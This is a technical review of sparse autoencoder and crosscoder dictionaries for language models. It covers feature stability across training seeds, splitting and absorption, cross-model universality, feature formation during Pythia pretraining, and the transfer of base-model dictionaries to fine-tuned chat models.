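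The synthetic test gave TopK the correct dictionary size and k, but nobody knows either number for a language model. Real dictionaries also leave an appreciable reconstruction error, and on real activations TopK has been the less stable design. The theorem requires k × C(m, k)² examples for m features, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of m. That is 940,800 examples in the synthetic test, but for 16,384 features with 64 active it is a number with more than 360 digits, far more than anyone could collect. The synthetic test succeeded with only 50,000 examples, so the requirement is stricter than necessary, but the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about dictionaries of practical size.

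One proposed remedy is to penalise large weights. When Jedryszek and Crook added such a penalty to their TopK dictionaries, the strictly shared fraction of live features rose from under 2% to about 35%. Adding a feature's direction to the model's activations also changed the generated text as expected in 13.0% of samples, up from 6.3%. However, the penalty left about 90% of the features dead, reducing the number of live features from 16,384 to 1,699 at k = 40. Since 2% of the larger dictionary is about 330 features and 35% of the smaller one is roughly 600, the number of reproducible features grew far less than the percentage did. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, but they did not test this directly.

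Pooling features from several runs avoids that loss. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* collects the features of independently trained dictionaries, removes near-duplicates, and initializes a new dictionary with the 16,384 that recur most often. After tuning on about 2 million tokens, this dictionary reconstructs activations almost as well as an ordinary one and contains fewer unstable features. However, the method requires training several dictionaries first.

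Predicting which features are stable using a single run takes less compute than repeated training. Lim and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to six statistics, including how often a feature activates, how strongly it activates, and how much reconstruction worsens without it. The regression had an AUC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for activation frequency alone. The best single statistic was crowding, the mean cosine between a feature's decoder and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, which had an AUC of 0.816. Crowded features recurred more often than isolated ones, contrary to what Lim and colleagues had expected.

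The classifier is useful for choosing features to study but cannot replace repeated training. Its test excluded features that matched in only one of the two other runs, which are presumably the hardest to classify. A classifier fitted on a dictionary trained on 50 million tokens scored only 0.697 on one trained on 1 billion. A classifier fitted on Pythia-70M scored 0.414 on GPT-2, which is worse than chance, but rescaling the statistics to GPT-2's own ranges raised the score to 0.772.

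### Splitting and absorption as effects of size and sparsity

Feature splitting can occur without any change in the model. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features on two frozen embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. One test measured how well the dictionaries for a Gemini embedding model represented inputs beginning with the letter A. For each prefix, the table gives the share of inputs that activate a feature.

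| Dictionary size | Feature | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | begins with "a" | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | begins with "a" | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 | begins with "ab" | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,048 | begins with "ap" | 0% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| 2,048 | begins with "as" | 3% | 0% | 0% | 78% |

The larger dictionary still has a general feature for "a", but it is now inactive on most inputs that have their own specific feature. This is feature absorption, in which the specific features also represent part of what the general one did, as in the earlier example of the word "short". Peng and colleagues decomposed the decoders of their smaller dictionaries into directions from their largest one. The decoder for "ab" was 0.85 times the specific "ab" direction plus 0.36 times the general "a" direction. Representing both directions with one feature frees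 one of the k active slots for another feature.

Absorption is therefore useful when few features can be active per input. In the main experiment, dictionaries of up to 4,096 features had 32 active features per input, while the two largest sizes had 128. The general "a" feature became less accurate as dictionaries grew from the smallest sizes, then recovered at the largest ones. When Peng and colleagues gave the small dictionaries as many active features as the large ones, the dip disappeared.

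Most features did not split in this way. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match of at least 0.7 in every larger dictionary. The choice of text made more difference, with only 26% to 59% of directions matching between 16,384-feature dictionaries trained on different collections of text. These results come from embedding models, and dictionaries for individual tokens of a chat model may behave differently.

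Absorption does not seem to be the main reason dictionaries trained from different seeds learn different features. Paulo and Belrose point out that absorption gets worse with fewer active features and with longer training, whereas agreement between seeds improves under both conditions.

When a general feature at one checkpoint is replaced by several specific ones at the next, the dictionary settings are an obvious possible cause. A larger dictionary or a smaller k could produce the split by itself. The settings could be responsible even if they are identical at both checkpoints. If further training makes the model represent more concepts on each token, the same k becomes a tighter limit, and absorption may increase even though the model still represents the general concept. Retraining both dictionaries with a larger k is a simple check. If the general feature reappears, the model had not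 lost it.

### How features can disagree while their spaces agree

Suppose that part of a model's activation lies in a plane and that the data are spread evenly in all directions within it. One training run produces a dictionary with three features in the plane, at 0°, 120° and 240°. Every point lies between two neighbouring features, so a weighted sum of those two reconstructs it exactly. Another run produces features at 60°, 180° and 300°, which also reconstruct every point exactly. The highest cosine between a feature in one dictionary and any feature in the other is cos 60°, or 0.5, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7.

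The ambiguity would disappear if the data lay along three distinct rays. Sparsity would then favour a dictionary aligned with the rays, because it would need only one active feature per point. Dictionaries trained from different seeds are therefore most likely to differ where several concepts share a small number of dimensions.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* tests this explanation on synthetic data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of them point in unrestricted directions, and the other 20 lie in a single plane. Trained dictionaries recovered the 80 in almost every run, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The plane itself was much more reproducible than those features.

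In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable features also account for most of the variation among another run's unstable features. These features span a large subspace, with an effective dimension of about 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable features. On average, a random subspace covering 60% of the dimensions would already capture about 60% of the variation among any set of vectors. Shared subspaces can explain some of the disagreement between seeds, but the paper does not claim they explain all of it.

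Even when features match, they may not represent the same concept, because in a crowded region another run will contain some direction with a cosine above 0.7 regardless. Lim and colleagues checked this by comparing activations. Stable features and their best matches activated on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best matches. For stable features, at least, a matching direction usually represents the same concept.

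### Separately trained models

The universality hypothesis is that different models converge on similar internal representations or, in its strongest form, that they learn the same features. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) test the weaker claim that the features of two models are arranged in similar ways even if individual features differ.

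They run the same text through both models and pair each feature with the one in the other dictionary whose activations correlate with it most. They then discard pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose top tokens have no word in common, and cases where several features share a partner. They compare the decoder vectors of the remaining pairs using singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which reduces each set of vectors to its main directions, finds linear combinations that correlate across the pairs, and averages the correlations. A score near 1 means one set is close to a linear transformation of the other, so rotating the whole space does not lower the score.

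The SVCCA score between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. Middle layers generally scored highest, and the first layer showed no significant similarity in any comparison. A stricter measure, which compares distances between features within each model, gave only 0.195 for the same layers, which was still far above chance. Groups of features for related concepts also scored well. The SVCCA score for 24 emotion features in two Pythia models was 0.83, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs.

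The filters typically kept about 20% of the pairs and selected for those that already responded to similar words. The scores therefore show only that a well-matched minority of features has a similar arrangement in both models. A comparison of Llama 3-8B-Instruct with Llama 3.1-8B kept 7% of pairs and scored 0.3. The two dictionaries also differed in size and activation rule, so the low score may reflect differences between the dictionaries more than differences between the models.

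Chen and colleagues apply their affine maps to pairs of models from the same family, one small and one large. To test a map, they run the first layers of one model, map the activation into the other model, and run that model's remaining layers. The map from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium gives a loss of 3.08, almost the same as GPT-2 small's own 3.07 and worse than GPT-2 medium's 2.77. The larger model can use the smaller one's activations, but it cannot recover information that they lack. The map from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B does worse, with a loss of 3.28, compared with 2.52 and 2.36 for the two models on their own.

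Dictionaries transferred by the map are better than random ones but clearly worse than dictionaries trained on the target model, with an FVU of up to 0.42 for the Gemma pair. One reason is that a dictionary from a narrower model covers only part of the wider model's space. Transferred dictionaries are still good starting points for training. For the two smallest Pythia models, starting from one reduced the computation needed to explain about 90% of the variance by 30% to 50%.

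Some kinds of features transfer better than others. Chen and colleagues rewrote sentences to change their meaning but keep their structure, then checked which features remained active. A feature for the last comma in a list would stay active, but a feature for food would not. In GPT-2, structural features transferred fairly consistently, whereas features tied to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. Vectors that make Gemma answer in a particular language were also uneven, working in the other model for some languages and hardly at all for others. Linear probes transferred better. On average over eight classification tasks, a probe trained on Pythia-70M and applied without retraining to mapped activations from Pythia-160M was about as accurate as one trained directly on Pythia-160M.

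An affine map between two checkpoints is, on its own, weak evidence that the later checkpoint has kept the earlier one's features, because similar maps partly connect models of different sizes that never shared weights. The models in each of Chen and colleagues' pairs were trained on the same data, so it is still unknown how similar they would be if their training text differed.

### The control that a checkpoint comparison needs

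In the GPT-2 experiment with 96 dictionaries, the average feature was missing from a quarter of the other runs. If an analyst trains one such dictionary before a model update that changes nothing, and another with a new seed afterwards, about 4,100 of the 16,384 features will still appear "lost" and about as many will appear "new".

Comparing checkpoints with separately trained dictionaries therefore requires a control that keeps the checkpoint fixed and changes only the seed. The control dictionaries should have the same size, sparsity rule, text and number of training tokens as the others, and the analyst should match their features by the same rule. If two seeds share 42% of features at one checkpoint and dictionaries from different checkpoints share 35%, the evidence for a change in the model is the gap of 7 percentage points, not the 65% of features without a match. Running the control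 at both checkpoints is safer because agreement between seeds may change as the model trains.

Dictionaries compared across checkpoints must also start from different seeds, or shared starting weights may inflate their agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, and they suspect that an earlier study's success in matching features across Gemma's layers depended on this. Data order should differ too. The main seed studies kept it fixed, so they may understate how much two fully independent runs differ.

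Repeated runs at the old checkpoint show how often a single feature should recur. A feature that reappears in half of all runs has a 1 in 8 chance of being absent from all three of three new dictionaries, even if the model has not changed. For a feature that reappears in 95% of runs, the chance is 1 in 8,000. At that rate, about one of the roughly 8,500 stable features in the GPT-2 dictionary would wrongly appear to be lost.

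## Features during pretraining

A language model changes most during pretraining, which starts from random weights and ends with the base model. Pythia's pretraining takes 143,000 steps of about 2 million tokens each. Its developers saved a checkpoint at step 0, at every power of two up to step 512, and then every 1,000 steps, so researchers can follow features from the random weights to the finished model.

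### Features of an untrained model

A dictionary fitted to a model with random weights already contains features for individual words. Xu and colleagues found them at step 0 of Pythia-410M using SAE-Track, a method that starts each checkpoint's dictionary from the previous one. They call a feature token-level if it mainly activates on one token, such as "century". A concept-level feature activates on several tokens related to the same concept. For example, a feature for user authentication activates on "authentication" and "getRole()". Token-level features can appear without training because each token enters the network as its own vector, and part of that vector survives the random layers. Most other features at step 0 respond to unrelated tokens.

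Ge and colleagues found a similar group of features with their crosscoder spanning 32 checkpoints. The decoders of these "initialization features" are long at step 0, shrink suddenly and recover around step 128, then slowly fade. In the first two layers of Pythia-160M, most features exist from the start.

Few other features form in the first thousand steps, although the loss falls quickly. Ge and colleagues suggest that the model first learns how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow it. They measured how far the model's predictions were from these frequencies in 10 million tokens of text. Both gaps closed early, and the training loss came close to the lowest value possible from these frequencies alone. Reducing the loss further requires more context, and most new features begin to form at about the time the loss nears this value.

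### How concepts form

Xu and colleagues followed 256 randomly chosen features by index number and read the text that activated each one most. They describe three phases. During initialization and warmup, token-level features coexist with noise. In the emergent phase, which includes their examples from steps 5,000 to 11,000, noisy features begin to respond to groups of related tokens. In the convergent phase, both the token-level features and those that respond to groups of tokens stabilize.

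Some token-level features keep their meaning throughout pretraining, while others change. One feature first activated on the word "firm" in every sense, including firm threats and landscape design firms. By the end of training, it still responded to the word, but less often, and its strongest examples all referred to companies.

Reading examples is subjective, so Xu and colleagues also use a numerical measure. For each feature, they take the 25 token occurrences that activate it most at the final checkpoint. They then run the same text through an earlier checkpoint t and compute

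M(t) = (mean cosine among those 25 activations) − (mean cosine among random activations)

M is high from the start for token-level features, but for concept-level features it starts lower and usually rises gradually. Warm starting cannot produce this rise, because M is calculated from the model's own activations and none of the earlier dictionaries. However, the final dictionary is used to choose the occurrences, so M misses any concept that formed and later vanished. M also fails when all activations point the same way. This happened early in the training of one small GPT-2 model, where random activations had a cosine near 1 and M fell almost to zero.

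More complex features tend to form later, though the relationship is weak. Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the step at which each feature's decoder vector was longest. Specific types of feature show a clearer order. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which activate when a sequence repeats and help predict how it continues, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order makes sense because induction relies on information about previous tokens.

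### The turning point near step 1,000

Because a crosscoder has a separate decoder for each checkpoint, Ge and colleagues could compare a feature's direction at any two points in training. In Pythia-160M, the directions before and after about step 1,000 were nearly orthogonal. They rotated gradually after that point, and the final directions were still notably similar to those just after it.

The near-orthogonality may partly reflect features that were barely present early on, rather than established concepts turning by 90°. Ge and colleagues measured it on emergent features, which mostly begin to form around step 1,000. Before then, the features' decoders are short and the data only weakly constrain their directions. The comparison also does not distinguish a rotation of the whole activation space from movements of individual features.

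Other measurements support a large change at about this time. *Crosscoding Through Time* compares the middle-layer activations of Pythia-1B across checkpoints without using a dictionary. The activations changed substantially between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens (roughly steps 64 to 2,000). Over the same period, the model's accuracy at matching verbs to singular and plural subjects rose from about 50% (chance) to over 90%.

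*Learning to Read Out* finds a similar period in the weights. It studies the unembedding matrix, or readout, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model scores a possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activation with that token's row. The method fits a single crosscoder to all the rows at 32 checkpoints. It needs no text, because each row belongs to the same token at every checkpoint.

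To find when the readout changes most, the study takes the geometric mean of six measures, including how far decoders rotate and how much their lengths change. This score is high only when all six measures are high together. In Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B, the score peaked between steps 512 and 1,600, and 20 of 21 dictionaries with different sizes, seeds and sparsity settings gave the same window. Shifting the six measures in time relative to each other rarely produced as strong a peak. In OLMo-2-7B, which has a different architecture and training recipe, the score peaked between steps 9,000 and 28,000, but this peak was not statistically distinguishable from chance (p = 0.12).

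The timing depends partly on the training setup. *Learning to Read Out* compares models of 31 million parameters that differed only in the readout's learning rate. The median feature peaked at step 128 with a quarter of the normal rate, step 64 with the normal rate, and step 32 with four times the normal rate. Halving the warmup period, during which the overall learning rate rises, did not move the peak. Step 1,000 is therefore better understood as a property of Pythia and similar training runs than as a constant for language models.

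A large early rotation would also affect studies that use a single frozen dictionary. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, trained a dictionary with 512 features on the final checkpoint of Pythia-12B and applied it to 24 earlier ones, using exam questions as input. Under 3% of the labelled concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps, compared with over 99% at the end. The early figure would be low whether the model lacked the concepts or represented them along other directions. The share of active concepts fell by 31.8 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 55.9 over the next 10,000 steps. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the model may have been reorganising its features, which seems more likely than losing and relearning so many school subjects.

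### Directions that move after the meaning has settled

Xu and colleagues compared each feature's decoder direction during training with its direction at the final checkpoint. The similarities were low and widely spread at first and moved towards 1 as training progressed. Xu and colleagues counted a feature as "formed" once it gained the meaning it kept until the end of training. Formed features continued to rotate, and their directions fully stabilised only late in training.

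This is the clearest evidence from pretraining that a concept can keep its meaning while its direction changes. Xu and colleagues plot the movement but give no average angle, so its size is uncertain. They also judge a feature's meaning from the examples that activate it most strongly, so they could have missed changes in its weaker activations.

SAE-Track's continuity theorem gives these comparisons little support. It limits an activation's movement in one training step to ηLG, but the proof assumes plain gradient descent, in which each update is the gradient times the learning rate. Pythia's developers used AdamW, which rescales the update for each weight, so the bound as written doesn't apply to Pythia. Even if it did, Xu and colleagues' example run uses checkpoints 5,000 steps apart after step 23,000, which would loosen the bound to 5,000ηLG.

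Warm starts could strongly bias the results towards continuity here. In that run, the first dictionary trained on 300 million tokens and most later ones on only 15 million, which may be too few to move a feature. It is harder to attribute the continued rotation of formed features to this bias, because the bias works against movement, but extra training alone could cause some of the rotation.

Xu and colleagues ran two checks. In the first, they trained a dictionary from scratch on the final checkpoint, and its reconstruction error and sparsity were similar to those of the tracked dictionary. But the seed experiments showed that dictionaries can be similar on both measures and still share few features.

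The second check ran the tracking backwards, starting with a dictionary for the final checkpoint and adapting it to earlier ones. It tested whether early features were taking up space in the dictionary and keeping out the complex features that form later. The overall pattern of formation and alignment was the same in both directions, so such crowding does not seem to explain the results. However, the reverse run also used warm starts, so it would share any bias towards continuity. Training fresh dictionaries with several seeds at a few checkpoints would be a stronger test.

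### How long features last

Most emergent features in Ge and colleagues' Pythia-160M crosscoder were present at more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. This is close to the maximum for a feature that formed at the turning point, because only 21 checkpoints (66%) date from step 1,000 or later. A typical feature that formed then was therefore present at nearly every later checkpoint.

These lifetimes are measured in checkpoints, which are much denser early in training. A feature that appeared at step 14,000 and lasted until the end would cover 90% of the training steps but only 12 of the 32 checkpoints, or 38%. A feature that never disappears can therefore have a short lifetime because it appeared after the early checkpoints.

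Whether features appear to persist also depends on how the dictionary is trained. *Learning to Read Out* uses nearly the same crosscoder design and classifies features by how their decoder lengths change over training. In one series of dictionaries for Pythia-160M, increasing the weight of the sparsity penalty from 0.4 to 1.8 raised the share of persistent features from 1.2% to 82.7%. The model, checkpoints and dictionary size were the same throughout.

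The choice of checkpoints also affects the results. In a Pythia-1B dictionary that included step 0, 24% of features were strong early and then decayed. That share fell to 0.02% in a dictionary that covered only step 256 onwards. Ge and colleagues' lifetimes come from one crosscoder on activations and may be sensitive to similar choices. However, they found nearly the same overall trends with half as many checkpoints, with different text, and in two other Pythia-160M models trained from different seeds.

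### One concept, several features over time

Ge and colleagues found rare cases of a form of splitting across training. Their largest crosscoder had three features that responded to long passages of repeated text. Each appeared abruptly, lasted for one continuous stretch of training, and then disappeared abruptly, and the three stretches did not overlap. Anyone tracking only one of these features would conclude that the model had lost the concept.

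To test this, they searched for features with similar directions in crosscoders of different sizes, from 6,144 to 98,304 features. After step 2,000, each checkpoint used almost exactly one feature for the concept, but the number of distinct features across the whole run increased with the size of the crosscoder. The model had kept the concept, but the larger crosscoders had split it into separate features for different periods of training.

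This differs from ordinary feature splitting, in which narrower features coexist. Ge and colleagues attribute the effect to small changes in which tokens activate the feature. A single crosscoder feature cannot represent such a change, but a larger dictionary has room for another feature. The effect occurred mainly in features that activate often, probably because small changes in their usage add reconstruction error on many tokens. The measured lifetimes of these features are therefore too short, and counts of newly formed features are too high.

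### When a feature matters for a task

A feature can be present without affecting the model's answers. *Crosscoding Through Time* measures its effect with sentences that have one correct and one incorrect continuation. After "The octopi", for example, "have" is correct and "has" is wrong. The model's preference is

m = log p(wrong) − log p(correct)

The indirect effect (IE) of a feature is the increase in m when the feature's activation is set to zero. A positive IE means the feature was helping the model choose correctly. The Relative Indirect Effect, or RelIE, compares two checkpoints:

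RelIE = |IE₂| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂|)

If removing a feature for plural nouns raises m by 0.1 at the first checkpoint and 0.4 at the second, its RelIE is 0.8. With three checkpoints, each gets its own share of the total. Removing thousands of features one at a time would be slow, so the study estimates the effects from gradients.

The crosscoders each cover two or three checkpoints of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B or BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model. The three-checkpoint versions gave results such as these:

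| Feature responds to | Model | Early share | Middle share | Final share | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipses, question marks and exclamation marks | BLOOM-1B | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Discontinued |
| The word piece "-ans" | Pythia-1B | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 | Fades |
| Relative pronouns in five languages | BLOOM-1B | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.32 | Persists |
| Prepositions | Pythia-1B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | Emerges |

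In Pythia-1B, accuracy on these sentences levelled off at about step 2,000, but some of the most important features changed after that. Many were important at both that checkpoint and the final one, while others mattered at only one of the two. Features for grammatical categories tended to replace features for individual word pieces.

After training on 6 billion tokens, BLOOM-1B had separate features for some grammatical roles in individual languages. Later checkpoints relied more on features that several languages shared, which is a form of merging. The overlap was greatest among languages written in the Latin alphabet and smaller for Arabic and Hindi.

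RelIE measures a feature's importance for one task, so a discontinued feature may still be present and serve other purposes. The ratio also does not reflect the size or sign of the effects. A feature that helped by 0.3 at first and later hurt by 0.3 would score 0.5, the same as one whose effect never changed. The study limits the problem with size by selecting the features with the largest effects before comparing them.

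Decoder length can be a poor guide to importance. The study removed the ten most important features one by one and compared the effects with both measures. On one agreement task in Pythia-1B, between about steps 64 and 512, the actual change in importance had a rank correlation of 0.93 with RelIE but only 0.32 with relative decoder length. The gap was usually smaller for later checkpoints, and in OLMo-1B decoder length sometimes did slightly better. Ge and colleagues' lifetimes rely on decoder length, so they more reliably indicate when a feature is readable than when the model uses it.

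A feature's effect can also grow because later parts of the model change. *Learning to Read Out* fitted new probes to the final activations of Pythia-6.9B at each checkpoint. By step 512, the probes could identify whether a subject was singular or plural almost perfectly, but the model's choice of verb was still at chance. Pythia-1B had a similar early gap. A feature for plural subjects could therefore stay the same while its indirect effect grew from almost nothing at step 512 to a large one at step 2,000, as the readout learned to use the information.

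### Where the designs agree

| Study | What the dictionary describes | Largest model | What keeps a feature's identity | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Activations, with one dictionary per checkpoint | 1.4B | Each dictionary starts from the previous one | Too little retraining can look like stability |
| Ge and colleagues | Activations from 32 checkpoints together | 6.9B | Shared activations on the same tokens | A shift in usage can look like a new feature |
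| *Crosscoding Through Time* | Activations from two or three checkpoints together | 1B | Shared activations on the same tokens | A feature's effect also depends on the task and later layers |
| *Learning to Read Out* | Readout weights from 32 checkpoints together | 7B | Shared feature values for each vocabulary token | Covers only the output matrix |

In all the activation studies, simple features for individual tokens appear first and more abstract ones follow. The crosscoder studies found a major reorganisation in Pythia within roughly the first 2,000 steps, just over 1% of training. Xu and colleagues found that features' directions kept changing after their meanings had stabilised, and *Crosscoding Through Time* found that the features underlying the model's accuracy kept changing after that accuracy had levelled off.

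The findings that agree on timing come mostly from Pythia models trained with similar recipes, so they are not as independent as they appear. Most of the activation studies also didn't train several dictionaries on one unchanged checkpoint as a control, so nobody knows how much of the slower, later change exceeds the variation between dictionary seeds.

### What small open models leave untested

Few other models have the checkpoints needed to repeat this work. *Learning to Read Out* lists several public collections with gaps at the critical time, so the turning point could have happened before the first useful checkpoint. Olmo 3 has no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000, TinyLlama's first intermediate checkpoint is at step 5,000, and SmolLM3's checkpoints are 40,000 steps apart.

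It is also unclear how feature stability changes with model size. In the main readout dictionaries, persistent features made up 7% of the total for Pythia-160M, 64% for Pythia-1B and 98% for Pythia-6.9B. Larger models might reuse more of their early structure, but the dictionaries also differed in size, and the largest model's used a different sparsity penalty. OLMo-2-7B, which is about as large as Pythia-6.9B, had mostly late-emerging features. Both results are weak evidence about current frontier models, which are far larger.

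Another gap is mid-training, a separate stage on a different mix of data that many developers now use to finish pretraining. Pythia has no such stage, and the OLMo-2-7B analysis stops before it. This late change of data resembles a model update more closely than the first thousand steps do, so knowing how it affects features would be more useful to someone maintaining a monitor.

These studies also test simple concepts, including grammar, repeated text, word categories and school subjects, which small models can learn and researchers can easily test for. Features for harmful requests or deception might form later or change more during training, but small base models may not represent them well enough for researchers to check.

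## Applying a base model's dictionary after fine-tuning

Training a dictionary can take billions of tokens, so developers would like to keep using the base model's dictionary after fine-tuning. Kissane and colleagues tested this in 2024 on three pairs of base and chat models. They trained one dictionary on a middle layer of each model, always on the same web text, and then ran each dictionary on the other model of the pair. These are some of their results, without the few tokens whose activations are extremely large:

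| Dictionary | Model it runs on | Active features per token | Loss without and with the dictionary | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Mistral-7B | 95 | 1.51 → 1.63 | 98.71% | 68.1% |
| Chat | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 101 | 1.70 → 1.78 | 99.01% | 69.2% |
| Base | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 126 | 1.70 → 1.80 | 98.85% | 60.9% |
| Chat | Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat | 27 | 2.99 → 3.42 | 95.75% | 76.1% |
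| Base | Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat | 18 | 2.99 → 3.23 | 97.64% | 59.2% |

The base dictionary recovers almost as much loss on Mistral's chat model as the chat model's own dictionary does, but it explains clearly less variance, even though it uses more features per token. For Qwen, the base dictionary recovers more loss but explains much less variance.

The zero baseline is partly responsible for Mistral's near-identical loss scores, because it turns a difference of 0.02 in loss into about 0.2 percentage points. The measures also weight errors differently. Suppose that a reconstruction misses the activation by a vector e. FVU depends only on the squared length of e, whereas the change in loss is approximately

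g · e + ½ eᵀHe

where g and H are the gradient and curvature of the loss with respect to the activation. An error in a direction that later layers ignore raises FVU and leaves the loss alone. The base dictionary's errors on Qwen's chat model are larger, but they evidently do less harm to next-token prediction.

A high loss score therefore offers little reassurance to someone who maintains a monitor. Kissane and colleagues measured the score on general text, where few tokens involve refusals or dangerous requests. A dictionary could miss most of what chat training added on those topics, and its average score would barely drop.

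The choice of text affected the result more than the choice of dictionary did. On replies that Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote to about 50 instructions, the base dictionary explained 49.7% of the variance, 11 percentage points less than on web text. Switching to the chat model's own dictionary, which was also trained only on web text, raised this by less than 5 points.

### Early failures

When the extreme tokens were included, the base dictionary's explained variance fell from 60.9% to 32.2% on Mistral-7B-Instruct, even though these tokens made up only 0.2% of the total. On Qwen it fell to −160% (an FVU of 2.6). Warm-starting from the base dictionaries, with the extreme tokens still included, raised explained variance to 65% for Mistral and 74% for Qwen.

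The base dictionary failed to transfer to the chat version of Gemma v1 2B, even with the extreme tokens excluded. It had an FVU of about 16 and activated 219 features per token instead of 39. Inserting its reconstructions raised the loss from 3.13 to 10.12. Kissane and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's weights, which differ far more than usual between the base and chat versions.

The same contrast appears with narrower fine-tuning. On a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned for mathematics, a base dictionary's explained variance fell from 68% to 58%, but inserting it raised the model's loss by almost the same amount as it had before fine-tuning (0.16 instead of 0.15). The base and fine-tuned activations had a mean cosine similarity of 0.96. A base dictionary failed on a Python-coding model built on the chat version of Gemma v1 2B, where the mean cosine was 0.67 and the FVU rose to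 about 11. Even so, about a tenth of that dictionary's ordinary features still responded to much the same tokens in both models, with activations that correlated above 0.8.

### Six models and the case for reuse

In 2026, Galichin and colleagues ran a larger test on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. They trained TopK dictionaries on 2 billion tokens of web text at three depths in each base model. Running the base model on chat text instead of web text raised FVU by about 5%, and running the chat model on the same chat text added another 2–3%. The paper does not specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases, but in either case the change of text raised FVU more than fine-tuning did.

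The transferred dictionaries were about 9% worse than dictionaries trained on the chat models with chat text. The chat dictionaries were trained on only 0.5 billion tokens, so training them on as many tokens as the transferred dictionaries might widen the gap.

The Qwen models showed almost no loss of quality under any condition. Galichin and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining already included a lot of conversation. Alternatively, FVU may not detect the loss. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a single direction accounts for about 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B. A dictionary that reconstructs this direction well gets an excellent FVU even if it reconstructs everything else poorly. That paper's dictionaries for this model explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Removing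 the first token of each text fixes the problem in Llama-3.1-8B but hardly helps in Qwen, where the direction still accounts for 99.7% of the variance. Galichin and colleagues excluded only start and end tokens, so their Qwen scores may be weak evidence about most of the features.

Kissane and colleagues had explained successful transfer by the similarity of the two models' activations. Galichin and colleagues argue that this cannot be the whole explanation. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through both models of each pair and kept those whose base activation x and chat activation x′ had a cosine below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. On them they computed two ratios. The Explained Ratio compares the dictionary's error with the distance between the two activations, where MSE is the mean squared error:

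ER = MSE(x′, x̂′) / MSE(x′, x)

A value below 1 means the base dictionary's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The Intersection Ratio, defined earlier, is the overlap of active features, here between the base and chat models.

The Explained Ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and the Intersection Ratio from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active features per token, an Intersection Ratio of 0.1 means that the two models share about 18 of them, and 0.5 means that they share about 67. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly recombines existing concepts, through a shift in feature usage that they call feature drift. They cite other work that supports this for particular behaviours. For example, a direction that makes a reasoning model backtrack already exists in its base model.

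The Explained Ratio is a weak test of this conclusion. For two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.8, the squared distance between them is 0.4 times their squared length. A dictionary whose squared error is 0.2 times the squared length would then score 0.5, in the middle of the reported range. The ratio shows that the dictionary still works roughly as usual on activations that have moved a long way, but not that each feature still stands for the same concept. With a frozen dictionary, a rotation also appears as a shift in usage, as it did with the French sentences in the two-dimensional example, so neither ratio distinguishes a rotation from a shift in usage.

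### Whether noise could produce the same overlap

A low Intersection Ratio would be less interesting if any change of the same size produced it. Galichin and colleagues did not include a random perturbation as a control, but a rough calculation can estimate its effect. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers. Adding a random perpendicular vector 0.48 times as long as the activation gives a result whose cosine with the original is 0.9. This shifts the activation's component along any one direction by about 0.48/√4096, or 0.8% of the activation's length. If 100 active features at right angles made up the whole activation, each would typically have a value of 10% of that length. Random noise should therefore leave most strongly active features active and mainly change which of the weak features near the cutoff are active.

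The number of features near the cutoff then matters. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how easily the set of active features changes in public TopK dictionaries for three small Pythia models. Removing one active feature at one layer changed the set at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases, and weakening the feature by 10% changed it in 19% to 25%. When a removal changed the set, the features that entered or left accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in feature activations, because a TopK feature jumps from zero to the cutoff value when it enters the set. In a ReLU dictionary, where features rise smoothly from zero, this share was 5%.

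These interventions are small and may replace only one or two features, so they do not show that noise could reduce the overlap to 0.1. They do show that an overlap score counts the loss of a barely active feature as much as the loss of a major one. Weighting the overlap by activation strength would be more informative.

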